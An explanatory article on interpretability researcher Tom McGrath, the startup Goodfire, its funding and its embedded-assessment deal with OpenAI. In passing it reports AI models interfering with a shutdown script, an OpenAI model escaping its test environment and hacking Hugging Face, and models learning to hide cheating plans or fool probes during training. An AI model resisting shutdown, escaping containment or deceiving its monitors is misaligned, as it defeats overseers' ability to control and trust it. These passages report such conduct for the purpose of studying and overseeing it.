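# Tom McGrath, Goodfire and whether interpretability research belongs in a startup or a frontier lab

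## How McGrath left DeepMind and Goodfire began

Tom McGrath is an AI researcher and the chief scientist of Goodfire, a San Francisco company he founded in 2024 with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam. Before that, he spent about four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In both jobs he has worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. His move raises the question of whether such research does better in a startup funded by investors and customers or in a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

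The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. An acquisition would have put Goodfire's researchers inside a lab. Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Goodfire among four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from within the company.

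### What interpretability researchers look at

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record its activations, but someone who only types questions into a chatbot can't see either.

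Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour. Other methods relate inputs to outputs, or build a simpler substitute model and explain that. In August 2024, McGrath and Balsam were interviewed on *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where McGrath described the mechanistic approach as concerned with "the internals of the model you actually have".

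One obstacle is that a single position in the activations often responds to several unrelated things. McGrath's example was a neuron in an image model that fires for both car wheels and cat ears. To separate such mixtures, researchers train a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder. It expands the activations at one layer, perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list that can run to millions of entries, then rebuilds the activations from that list. In the simplest version, training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in the list. The penalty leaves most entries at zero for any given input. When the method works, each entry, called a feature, switches on for one recognisable concept, and researchers can turn it up or down and watch the model's behaviour change. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals,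 and researchers can't label some of the features.

### McGrath's work at DeepMind

McGrath came to AI from a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and, as he told The Cognitive Revolution, fell in love with interpretability research while he was there. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also lists work on training data, the quality of the human feedback used to train language models, and the evaluation of generalist reinforcement-learning agents, which learn many different tasks by trial and error.

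McGrath's early interpretability work was on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from the network's activations. They trained probes, simple models that try to predict one property from the activations, for a wide range of concepts. They did this at every block of the network and for many checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from successive points in its training, so they could plot what the network had learned, when, and in which layers. Early in training, its evaluation of a position depended mostly on material; king safety and mobility came to matter later. A second training run developed in much the same way. McGrath and his colleagues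 cautioned that a probe measures correlation, so it cannot show that AlphaZero uses a concept when it picks a move.

A 2023 follow-up by Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, found that top players could learn new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero. The researchers searched for directions in the activations that explained AlphaZero's plans, and kept those that carried information missing from human games and that helped another AI agent when taught to it. They then turned these into puzzles. Four leading grandmasters found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often after studying examples than before. Four is a small sample, and agreement with AlphaZero is an indirect measure of understanding, but it is still unusual for interpretability research to teach experts something about their own subject.

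By 2023 McGrath had moved to language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, later layers partly made up for the loss. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each remaining layer pushed towards the model's original answer. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the compensation restored about 70% of the lost support for that answer. Part of it came from other attention layers contributing more, and part from late layers that normally dampen the top answer but dampened it less.

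This matters because a standard way for interpretability researchers to study part of a network is to disable it and see what breaks. If the rest of the network compensates, an important part can look unimportant. Earlier researchers had suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which ruled that explanation out.

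*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which McGrath also co-authored, traced some of this self-repair to attention heads that stop a model from repeating words it has already seen. The paper found that this is the main role of one head in GPT-2 Small, a small model that OpenAI had released publicly. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" again; the head detects this, attends to the first "love" and lowers the word's score, which leaves room for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. On one narrow task, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites both language-model papers.

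McGrath's part in setting up DeepMind's interpretability team is less clear. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), the company's launch announcement, written by an early employee, credits him with founding the mechanistic interpretability team. *Goodfire* (Mehta, 2025), an investment-research profile, calls him a co-founder of the team. The company now says more loosely that its staff includes "founding members of interpretability efforts" at DeepMind and OpenAI. The first and last of these descriptions come from Goodfire, which has an interest in its scientist's standing. The safest reading is that he was one of the team's founders.

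The team existed by February 2023, when the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Neel Nanda as about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Nanda later told another podcast, 80,000 Hours, that the lead stepped down a few months after he arrived and that he ended up in the role. He did not name the lead in that remark, so it does not establish what post McGrath held. The team continued after McGrath left. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes its turn away from completely reverse-engineering models and towards methods it can test on concrete safety tasks.

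### From DeepMind to South Park Commons

McGrath left DeepMind in 2023 with no company to go to. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was still excited about interpretability but "not quite sure what I wanted to do with that". He spent a while at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people working out what to do next. He decided to test, through a company, whether he could make interpretability useful, and wrote a document about an interpretability business. Meanwhile, Ho and Balsam were talking to people across the field. Balsam recalled that the document contained many of the ideas he and Ho had been discussing, and that someone in the interpretability community put them in touch with McGrath.

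Some accounts date the departure later, including Mehta's, which says McGrath left Google in March 2024 to join South Park Commons. The better evidence points to 2023. McGrath gave that year in the interview, his MATS profile says late 2023, and the copy suppression paper, from October 2023, already lists him as independent and notes that he did part of the work at DeepMind. March 2024 may be when he joined South Park Commons, but that is a guess.

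McGrath left DeepMind before there was a plan for Goodfire. He had already gone by mid-December 2023, when Ho published a post on the forum LessWrong, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. Ho wrote that he would start an organisation in the new year and listed eleven candidates, including testing software, security agents, expert data labelling and interpretability software. He remarked that it was "quite early" for the research behind interpretability software. Because McGrath settled on a company only after leaving the lab, his exit is weak evidence that a startup suits this research better than a lab does.

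### RippleMatch and the first plan

Ho and Balsam came from recruiting software. Ho founded RippleMatch in 2016, after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, and Balsam was its founding engineer. By Ho's account, the company had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers. So he knew how to raise venture capital and sell software to large firms, neither of which McGrath had done at DeepMind. Balsam had led RippleMatch's core platform and machine learning teams and had built language models into its product. RippleMatch needed to be sure that its systems did not discriminate between job candidates, but he found that nobody could give that assurance for a large language model, which ruled such models out for some uses. Goodfire would later try to sell a solution to this problem. Both men grew worried about the risks of AI, and in 2023 they gave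 notice within a week of each other.

The three founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Mehta, and that August announced $7 million in first funding, much less than in later rounds. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' financial interests. The law gives directors wide discretion over that balance, and the company can take venture capital and pay returns like any other. Ho had favoured this structure in his December post. He thought investors would be wary of anything more unusual because OpenAI's nonprofit board had just dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive.

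Goodfire first planned to build tools on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It would record activations from Meta's Llama models, train sparse autoencoders on them, use other language models to label the resulting features, and give developers an interface for finding features and turning them up or down. The founders told The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had made a small investment in the company, that they would start with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and then move to the 405-billion version. Balsam expected a good part of the money to go on computing. Running the language model to collect activations accounted for most of that cost, so the team saved the activations to disk and reused them to train many autoencoders. Goodfire released its first product, Ember, in December 2024, covering an 8-billion and a 70-billion Llama model. The company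 has since widened its aims to include intentional design, its name for using interpretability to steer what a model learns in training. McGrath and Balsam discussed this in March 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

Open-weight models were the obvious place for Goodfire to begin, since Anthropic and OpenAI had applied sparse autoencoders to their own models, which outsiders could not access. But this meant Goodfire could study only models that other companies had decided to release. DeepMind was also working on open-weight models. McGrath noted in the 2024 interview that it had just published sparse autoencoders for two of its own small ones, free for anyone to use.

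### Three tests for comparing a startup with a lab

Commercial pressure is the effect that the need for revenue, customers or investors has on what researchers work on. In a reply to Ho's post, a member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, described how this pressure works. A company may build a product to fund its safety research, then move its best people to the product because the company's survival depends on it. Or it may set out to examine the riskiest models and find that far more customers want help with ordinary ones. Each step is easy to justify at the time. Labs face this pressure too, since they sell models and can redirect an interpretability team towards whatever the next release needs. Whichever side loses less safety-relevant research to products and sales does better. The evidence includes research programmes that an organisation has kept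 running for years without a buyer, and ones it has dropped or reshaped to suit customers.

Model access means how much of a model researchers can examine and change, how capable that model is, and whether someone else can withdraw permission. Researchers with the least access see only a model's answers. With the weights, they can record activations and disable parts of the model. With checkpoints and training data, they can also study how the model developed, and with control of training they can change the process and run it again. McGrath's own papers used different levels of access. Anyone with a computer could have done the copy suppression work on GPT-2 Small. The Hydra experiments used a model that DeepMind kept in-house, although outsiders could look for the same effect in an open one. The first AlphaZero study depended on checkpoints from DeepMind's own training runs. Between a startup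 and a frontier lab, the one with better access is the one whose researchers can examine and change the most capable current models more fully, sooner and with less risk of losing permission.

Research freedom depends on who chooses the questions and who can delay, edit or block the results. It includes the freedom to publish negative findings, and above all findings that embarrass the researchers' employer, a customer or an investor. Startups and frontier labs should be compared by how much of their own agenda researchers set and how freely they can publish such findings without anyone's approval. A long publication list is weak evidence of freedom, because a company can publish a lot and still withhold the one paper that would hurt it. Freedom can also conflict with access. OpenAI's protocols for Goodfire and the other assessors included rules on conflicts of interest and the timing of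 publication, so a startup that gets closer access to a frontier model may have to accept limits on what it can say about the model and when.

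## What founders and lab researchers say

### Customers as a test of research

McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that so much had happened in interpretability that it would probably be useful, and that founding a company was the best way to test this. He said some methods make "a cool paper" but don't work well in practice, while others are already good enough. A company learns which methods work through "contact with reality", he said, and can then have its researchers work on the ones that don't.

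Myra Deng, who wrote Goodfire's launch announcement and is now its head of product, described some of the company's failures in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. Goodfire's first programming interface, which steered models through their features, worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples). Sparse autoencoders were also worse at detection than the team had expected. Probes trained on the raw activations often detected made-up facts, harmful requests or personal data better than probes trained on the autoencoder's features. According to Deng, McGrath spends a lot of his time talking to customers, and the company chooses research problems partly from what goes wrong.

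Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer, gave Goodfire a messier problem than a researcher would probably have set. Rakuten wanted to catch personal information in users' queries before sending the queries to outside providers. Goodfire couldn't train on real customer data, so it trained on synthetic text and hoped the result would carry over. The filter had to work in English and Japanese and pick out the exact words to remove, whereas a simpler research version might only label whole sentences. The autoencoder did well here, which Deng attributes to noisy training data.

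Researchers can learn from customers, but a lab team can learn similar lessons without selling anything. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reported Nanda's view that simple probes had beaten fancier techniques and that sparse autoencoders had fallen short of the field's early hopes.

### What customers will pay for

Balsam went further in 2024, saying the best way to make interpretability useful to the world was to create something people want to pay for. That works for problems customers already know they have. A retailer knows that leaking personal data is costly. It has much less reason to pay someone to check the model it uses for a hidden tendency to deceive, which may not exist and hasn't cost it anything yet.

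Nanda accepts part of the argument. He told 80,000 Hours that, with some exceptions such as testing, safety work that does nothing to make models more useful is probably bad safety work, because an unreliable model is also a bad product. But he doesn't think companies will do enough if they wait for a commercial reason. Once a fault becomes urgent, engineers use the standard fix, which is to add training data aimed at that fault. Nanda expects this to fail against deception and wants other tools to be ready by then, which means somebody has to pay for them before there is much demand.

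When Balsam and McGrath returned to The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, Balsam replied that Goodfire has a commercial reason to be careful. The company has begun using probes in training, for example by penalising a model when a probe detects a made-up fact. The model could learn to fool the probe while still making things up. Goodfire also sells monitoring that relies on reading a model's internals, so training that made those readings unreliable would damage one of its own products.

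This is a fair point about faults that customers monitor for, but paying customers are poor evidence that a method deals with deception, the most dangerous problem. Balsam said he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. McGrath said nobody should use them on a frontier training run yet, partly because they might ruin Anthropic's plan to keep interpretability as an independent check on its models.

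### Paying for computing and for people

When the host asked why Goodfire wasn't a nonprofit, Balsam also cited the cost of computing as a reason for raising venture capital. In 2024 he called scale one of the big bottlenecks, since training a sparse autoencoder on every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing power. This argument looked weaker a year later, when McGrath said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that Goodfire couldn't productively spend a million dollars on a single training run for an interpretability model. He said the field was short of good methods, and more computing wouldn't supply them. Balsam mostly agreed, though he thought existing methods were already useful to customers.

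If methods are the bottleneck, money is mainly useful for hiring people to invent them. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, and he called for far more investment and talent. But a nonprofit can hire researchers too, so the need to hire them is a weaker reason why Goodfire had to be a company.

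Goodfire's business has also changed since 2024, when Balsam imagined interfaces for regulators, auditors, software developers and frontier labs. By March 2026 he was describing deals starting at seven figures, in which Goodfire works closely with organisations in the life sciences, finance and government on the models they care about. At that price, the real-world problems Goodfire sees are mostly those of large organisations with money to spend.

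A lab team doesn't have to find such customers. Nanda told Wiblin that his team had a lot of autonomy and could start on a problem that it expected to become a big deal in six or twelve months. For example, some models told to do a set of maths problems had interfered with a script that would shut them down before they finished. Nanda wanted to know whether this was a real warning sign, and his team investigated even though his manager thought the project was boring. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction mattered more. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the interference stopped.

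Customers seem unlikely to pay for that result, but the project didn't need a lab either. Nanda pointed out that anyone could have done it with a good open reasoning model.

Lab funding also comes with commercial pressure. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. He cited mortgage assessments as one area where opaque models face barriers, because the law can require an explanation. Goodfire is seeking some of the same business. Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, so he evidently thought that labs could underfund it. Although a lab team may not need a product to sell, it still depends on its leaders' continued interest in the research.

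### Which models each side can study

In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* (2025), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the host asked Ho why Goodfire should be independent of the labs. Ho answered that lab researchers usually study their employer's own models. He said they can make "incredible progress" that way, but an independent company can compare language, image, video and genomics models with different designs.

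A scientific reason to want this range is that researchers can check what they find in a model of the physical world against known facts. When Goodfire studied Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, it could match the model's features to kinds of sequence that biologists had already labelled. Researchers seldom have comparable labels for a chatbot. It is less clear how much they can learn about deception in a language model by studying a DNA model.

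Independence also doesn't give Goodfire access to the strongest models. It can work with very large open-weight ones. In the Latent Space episode, an engineer steered Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, while it looked for a bug in some code. In a 2026 interview with South Park Commons, McGrath discussed an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks interpretability could help with failures like this, but Goodfire could look inside that model only with OpenAI's permission.

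Lab researchers already have access to their companies' models. Nanda said his team could work directly with Google's models and knew which tests the Gemini developers cared about, some of which aren't public. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In another Anthropic experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei also wrote that many parts of the field don't require huge computing resources, and he encouraged academics and independent researchers to join.

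### Influence inside a lab

Nanda's best argument for working in a lab is that DeepMind's safety team is much better placed than anyone outside to get a safety technique into Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The people who decide whether to adopt a technique want to know whether it solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse, what it costs to run and how hard it is to build in. Academics often miss the second question. Nanda said papers often don't check, for example, whether a monitor that spots criminal requests also flags ordinary ones, which would make it of little use.

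Interpretability techniques are particularly hard to build into a lab's models. Suppose researchers found a feature for ethical behaviour in Gemini and wanted to turn it up. This would take very little extra computation, but they would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams use, and those teams would have to find out whether the change might break their own work. A separate program that only reads the model's finished text meets less resistance. So even inside a lab, it may be easier to win support for methods that never look inside the model.

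The 2025 interviews offer only modest evidence that this influence extends to interpretability findings. DeepMind had recently set up an applied interpretability team under Arthur Conmy, one of McGrath's co-authors on the copy suppression paper, and the team was still trying to develop tools for the models that Google's customers use. By early 2026 Goodfire had a filter in daily use at Rakuten, although the stakes there are lower. Nanda also wants his team to tell DeepMind's decision makers when an alarming result isn't really alarming, so that they will listen when one is. His shutdown finding was of that kind, but it came from reading the model's own words and changing its instructions.

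Wiblin asked Nanda about a more sceptical view from Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which evaluates AI models. Barnes thinks that researchers often have more freedom outside the labs, and that technical people who join a lab hoping to change its decisions tend to lack the time and the political skill. Nanda saw "some truth" in this. He said that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do so by producing evidence and working code for a few senior colleagues who influence decisions directly. He also conceded that some industry teams give researchers much less autonomy than others, and that a PhD can be a better place to start a new line of research.

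Outsiders can still influence labs. Nanda praised METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, for talking to lab staff throughout a project instead of presenting them with the finished work. A startup can do the same, but it then depends on someone inside the lab to act on its findings.

### Freedom to speak

In 2024 McGrath praised interpretability researchers for being open about what worked, and added "long may it continue". In March 2026 he said that Goodfire was being more "cagey" than he found comfortable as a scientist. One reason was commercial, and the other was that some of the work on training might be dangerous, and a company that has published everything except the last step can no longer hold the work back. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell which one explains why Goodfire withheld a particular result. Mark Bissell, the engineer who demonstrated Kimi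 K2, told Latent Space that much of the core work with partners was under nondisclosure agreements.

Balsam said that Goodfire wants to develop its methods in public as much as possible, and that it had published its work on made-up facts in detail. He also said that if the company ever solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, it would not keep the solution to itself for profit. Other researchers can check the published method but not this promise, which concerns a situation that may never arise.

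Labs do publish some unwelcome results. In the March 2026 interview, the host of The Cognitive Revolution praised OpenAI for showing that if developers punish a model when its written reasoning reveals plans to cheat, the cheating can fall at first and then return, by which time the model has learned to hide its plans. But this is a warning about a training method, so it doesn't show how freely researchers may publish findings that embarrass their employer.

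### What the witnesses have at stake

Nearly all of these people have a salary or shares that depend on the answer. Ho, Balsam and McGrath need investors and customers to believe in interpretability. Nanda works for Google DeepMind and used his interview to recruit for it. Amodei runs a competing lab that has invested in Goodfire, and he thanked McGrath for comments on drafts of his essay. In 2024, after going through the sceptics' arguments, McGrath said he couldn't believe them too much, or he would be doing something else.

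Their forecasts roughly fit their interests. Ho predicted in 2025 that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028, although he wrote in his essay that success was not guaranteed. Amodei bet that researchers would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. Nanda, who has no company to raise money for, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. His pessimism is more convincing because he leads an interpretability team. McGrath's admission about secrecy is also more convincing because it does not help Goodfire.

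The interviews are good evidence of why people chose a startup or a lab and what worries them about the choice. They can't show which setting produces better research, because nobody has tried the same project in both. McGrath comes closest, having worked in both, but he did so at different times, with different tools and on different models. He studied chess and in-house language models at DeepMind, and mostly open-weight and customers' models at Goodfire.

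## What funding records and access agreements show

### What the investors bought

By February 2026, Goodfire had announced three funding rounds totaling $207 million. The founders took venture capital mostly to pay for computing and hiring, but investors also have expectations of the company.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | $7 million |
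| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | $57 million |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | $207 million |

Anthropic took part in the $50 million round, and The Information still described Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed" in November 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the latest round, lists the venture firm B Capital as lead investor, alongside Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Salesforce Ventures, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. South Park Commons, where McGrath went after DeepMind, is also on the list, so it interviewed him in 2026 as an investor in Goodfire.

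A venture capital fund expects many of its companies to return little or nothing, so it needs a few to grow many times over. It usually gets its money back when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. An investor who bought in at a $1.25 billion valuation and hoped for ten times its money would need Goodfire to be worth about $12.5 billion, and more if later rounds diluted its share. If buyers valued Goodfire at, for example, twenty times its yearly revenue, it would need about $625 million a year, or 625 contracts at $1 million each, which papers alone won't bring in. A foundation that gives a nonprofit a grant may also want results, but it doesn't receive shares that it could later sell.

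Public benefit status gives Goodfire's directors some protection from this pressure. If they refused a high offer because they distrusted the buyer, shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit against them. But the directors could just as lawfully accept the offer. In Delaware, where most venture-funded companies register, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors weigh the public purpose against profit. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. The status doesn't give researchers a right to publish, and it doesn't stop managers from closing a research programme that has no customers.

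### The reported talks with OpenAI

The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had explored acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the talks. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, a newsletter the outlet published the same day, added that the two companies had discussed either an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, so OpenAI may have wanted certain people as much as Goodfire's software.

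Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his AI newsletter, wrote that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This is ambiguous, because the founders may think they can do more good as an independent company or may expect the company to be worth more than $5 billion.

If the report is right, Goodfire refused an offer of about four times its February valuation. The refusal is better evidence that the founders want to stay independent than anything they said in interviews, because it meant giving up money. It doesn't show that they want independence for the sake of the research.

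Staying separate also leaves Goodfire with conflicts of interest. Goodfire now works at OpenAI, which has considered buying it, and founders who might one day sell to OpenAI have a reason not to embarrass it. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, owns part of Goodfire and could gain from a finding that made OpenAI look careless. How much this matters depends partly on the size of Anthropic's stake, since a small shareholder usually has little say over what a company publishes.

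### Four levels of access

Investors' money pays for computers and staff, but only a model's owner can let outsiders look inside a closed model. With the most basic access, researchers send text prompts through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and read the replies. This lets them measure how often a model lies, refuses a request or completes a dangerous task. They can sometimes explain a behaviour too, as Nanda's team did in its shutdown project by reading a model's written reasoning. But companies don't always show outsiders the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving it to several outside testers as a form of deeper access. OpenAI had also given some testers early checkpoints and versions of models with fewer safeguards.

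Downloadable weights are enough for most mechanistic interpretability, including the copy suppression study and the work behind Ember. A model's developer can't take back copies that researchers have already downloaded.

Studying large open models still takes a lot of equipment. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model that Goodfire hoped to study in 2024 represents each token, a word or piece of a word, with 16,384 numbers, called activations, at every layer. At two bytes per number, storing one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes about 33 terabytes, while the text itself would take up only about four gigabytes. Saving the activations from all 126 layers would take more than 4,000 terabytes. Researchers can avoid this by saving only a few layers, or by using the activations as the model produces them and then discarding them.

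By February 2026, Goodfire had published an engineering post on collecting activations from an open model with a trillion parameters, about two and a half times as many as the largest Llama model it had planned to use. This weakens one argument for doing the research in a frontier lab, since a well-funded startup can evidently handle very large models on its own, as long as someone releases them.

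Researchers can use the same methods on private weights under a contract. For example, they could repeat the Hydra experiments on a current commercial model, or look for the internal cause of a failure that the model's owner has seen. But the owner decides who may run what and for how long, and often what they may publish. OpenAI attached sample terms to its 2025 post from its agreements with outside groups that test models before release. The testers needed written approval to publish their work, and could publish it only for non-commercial purposes. The contract terms and anything the testers discovered by using an unreleased model were confidential, and they could use confidential information only to do the job OpenAI had given them.

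These sample terms may differ from Goodfire's. But they would be harder for a startup to accept than for a university or nonprofit, because a startup also wants to use what it learns to improve its product.

Researchers who have a model's checkpoints and training data can study when it learned a behaviour, as McGrath did with AlphaZero, and which examples it learned from. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes both for its open models, so outsiders can study them this way without a contract. To do the same with the strongest closed models, they need the lab's help.

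This deepest access matters for safety as well as for science. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could also do harm while only the company's own staff were using it. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of a model, which outsiders can't check by examining the weights.

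### OpenAI's terms for the four assessors

Embedded assessments give outsiders some of this deeper access by letting them work inside the lab. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues recommended that such assessments run continuously, with assessors publishing detailed reports at least every quarter and having a clear way to escalate problems. That same month, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had already said it would set up a similar programme.

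OpenAI announced more limited arrangements on 16 November 2026. The assessors it chose are Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. They may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task.

| Assessor | Task | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing model internals | No period given | Findings as the work progresses |
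| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, including questions it couldn't assess |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | No period given; the first phase covers one run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks | One report, on released models only |

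All four can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also means the public may learn of a problem only once OpenAI has a solution.

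Apollo has fairly detailed protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as essential to the pilot. That right is an improvement on the 2025 sample terms, which made the contract itself confidential.

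Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has editorial control of its report, takes no payment, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will, however, give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

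METR has the most explicit freedom to choose its own questions. Within the training run it agreed on with OpenAI, METR sets the priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. It can sample from the run's checkpoints and read records of what the model did in training and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another assessment, of the monitors.

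Goodfire will use its own platform to work with OpenAI's researchers on monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training. Those researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they will use to improve safety. The passage of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes also allows for publication, but it has no equivalent of Apollo's protection for unfavourable findings or METR's right to set priorities. If Goodfire finds a fault and OpenAI quickly fixes it, both companies could consider the work a success even if the public never hears about it.

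### Assessor or contractor

Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. The description fits the published terms. Goodfire's main role is to help the company it is examining, unlike an auditor, whose main duty is to the people who rely on the audit.

Contract work can still make models safer. Goodfire now has some of the insider's influence that Nanda values, without selling itself to OpenAI. Its researchers can look at training runs they couldn't study from outside, and the people who can change those runs will read the results. The arrangement lets McGrath work on frontier models again, but he loses some freedom if OpenAI chooses the problems.

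OpenAI could use the findings to monitor and debug a run without training on them in the way McGrath warned against. Its researchers could, for instance, use a probe to find bad training data without rewarding the model for satisfying the probe. It would help to know whether Goodfire's agreement rules out training on the findings, which is the more dangerous use.

Goodfire's commercial incentives would matter even if OpenAI put no pressure on it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that it never made payment depend on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company that hopes for a second contract or a better acquisition offer still has a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

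Other critics complained about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. If anyone not on a list of pre-approved employees approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

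OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Both points are fair for a pilot, but OpenAI still controls how much the assessors see. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

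Researchers who work for the lab get wider access, but they can lose it too. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Of the four assessors, Goodfire seems closest to being hired for a specific job.

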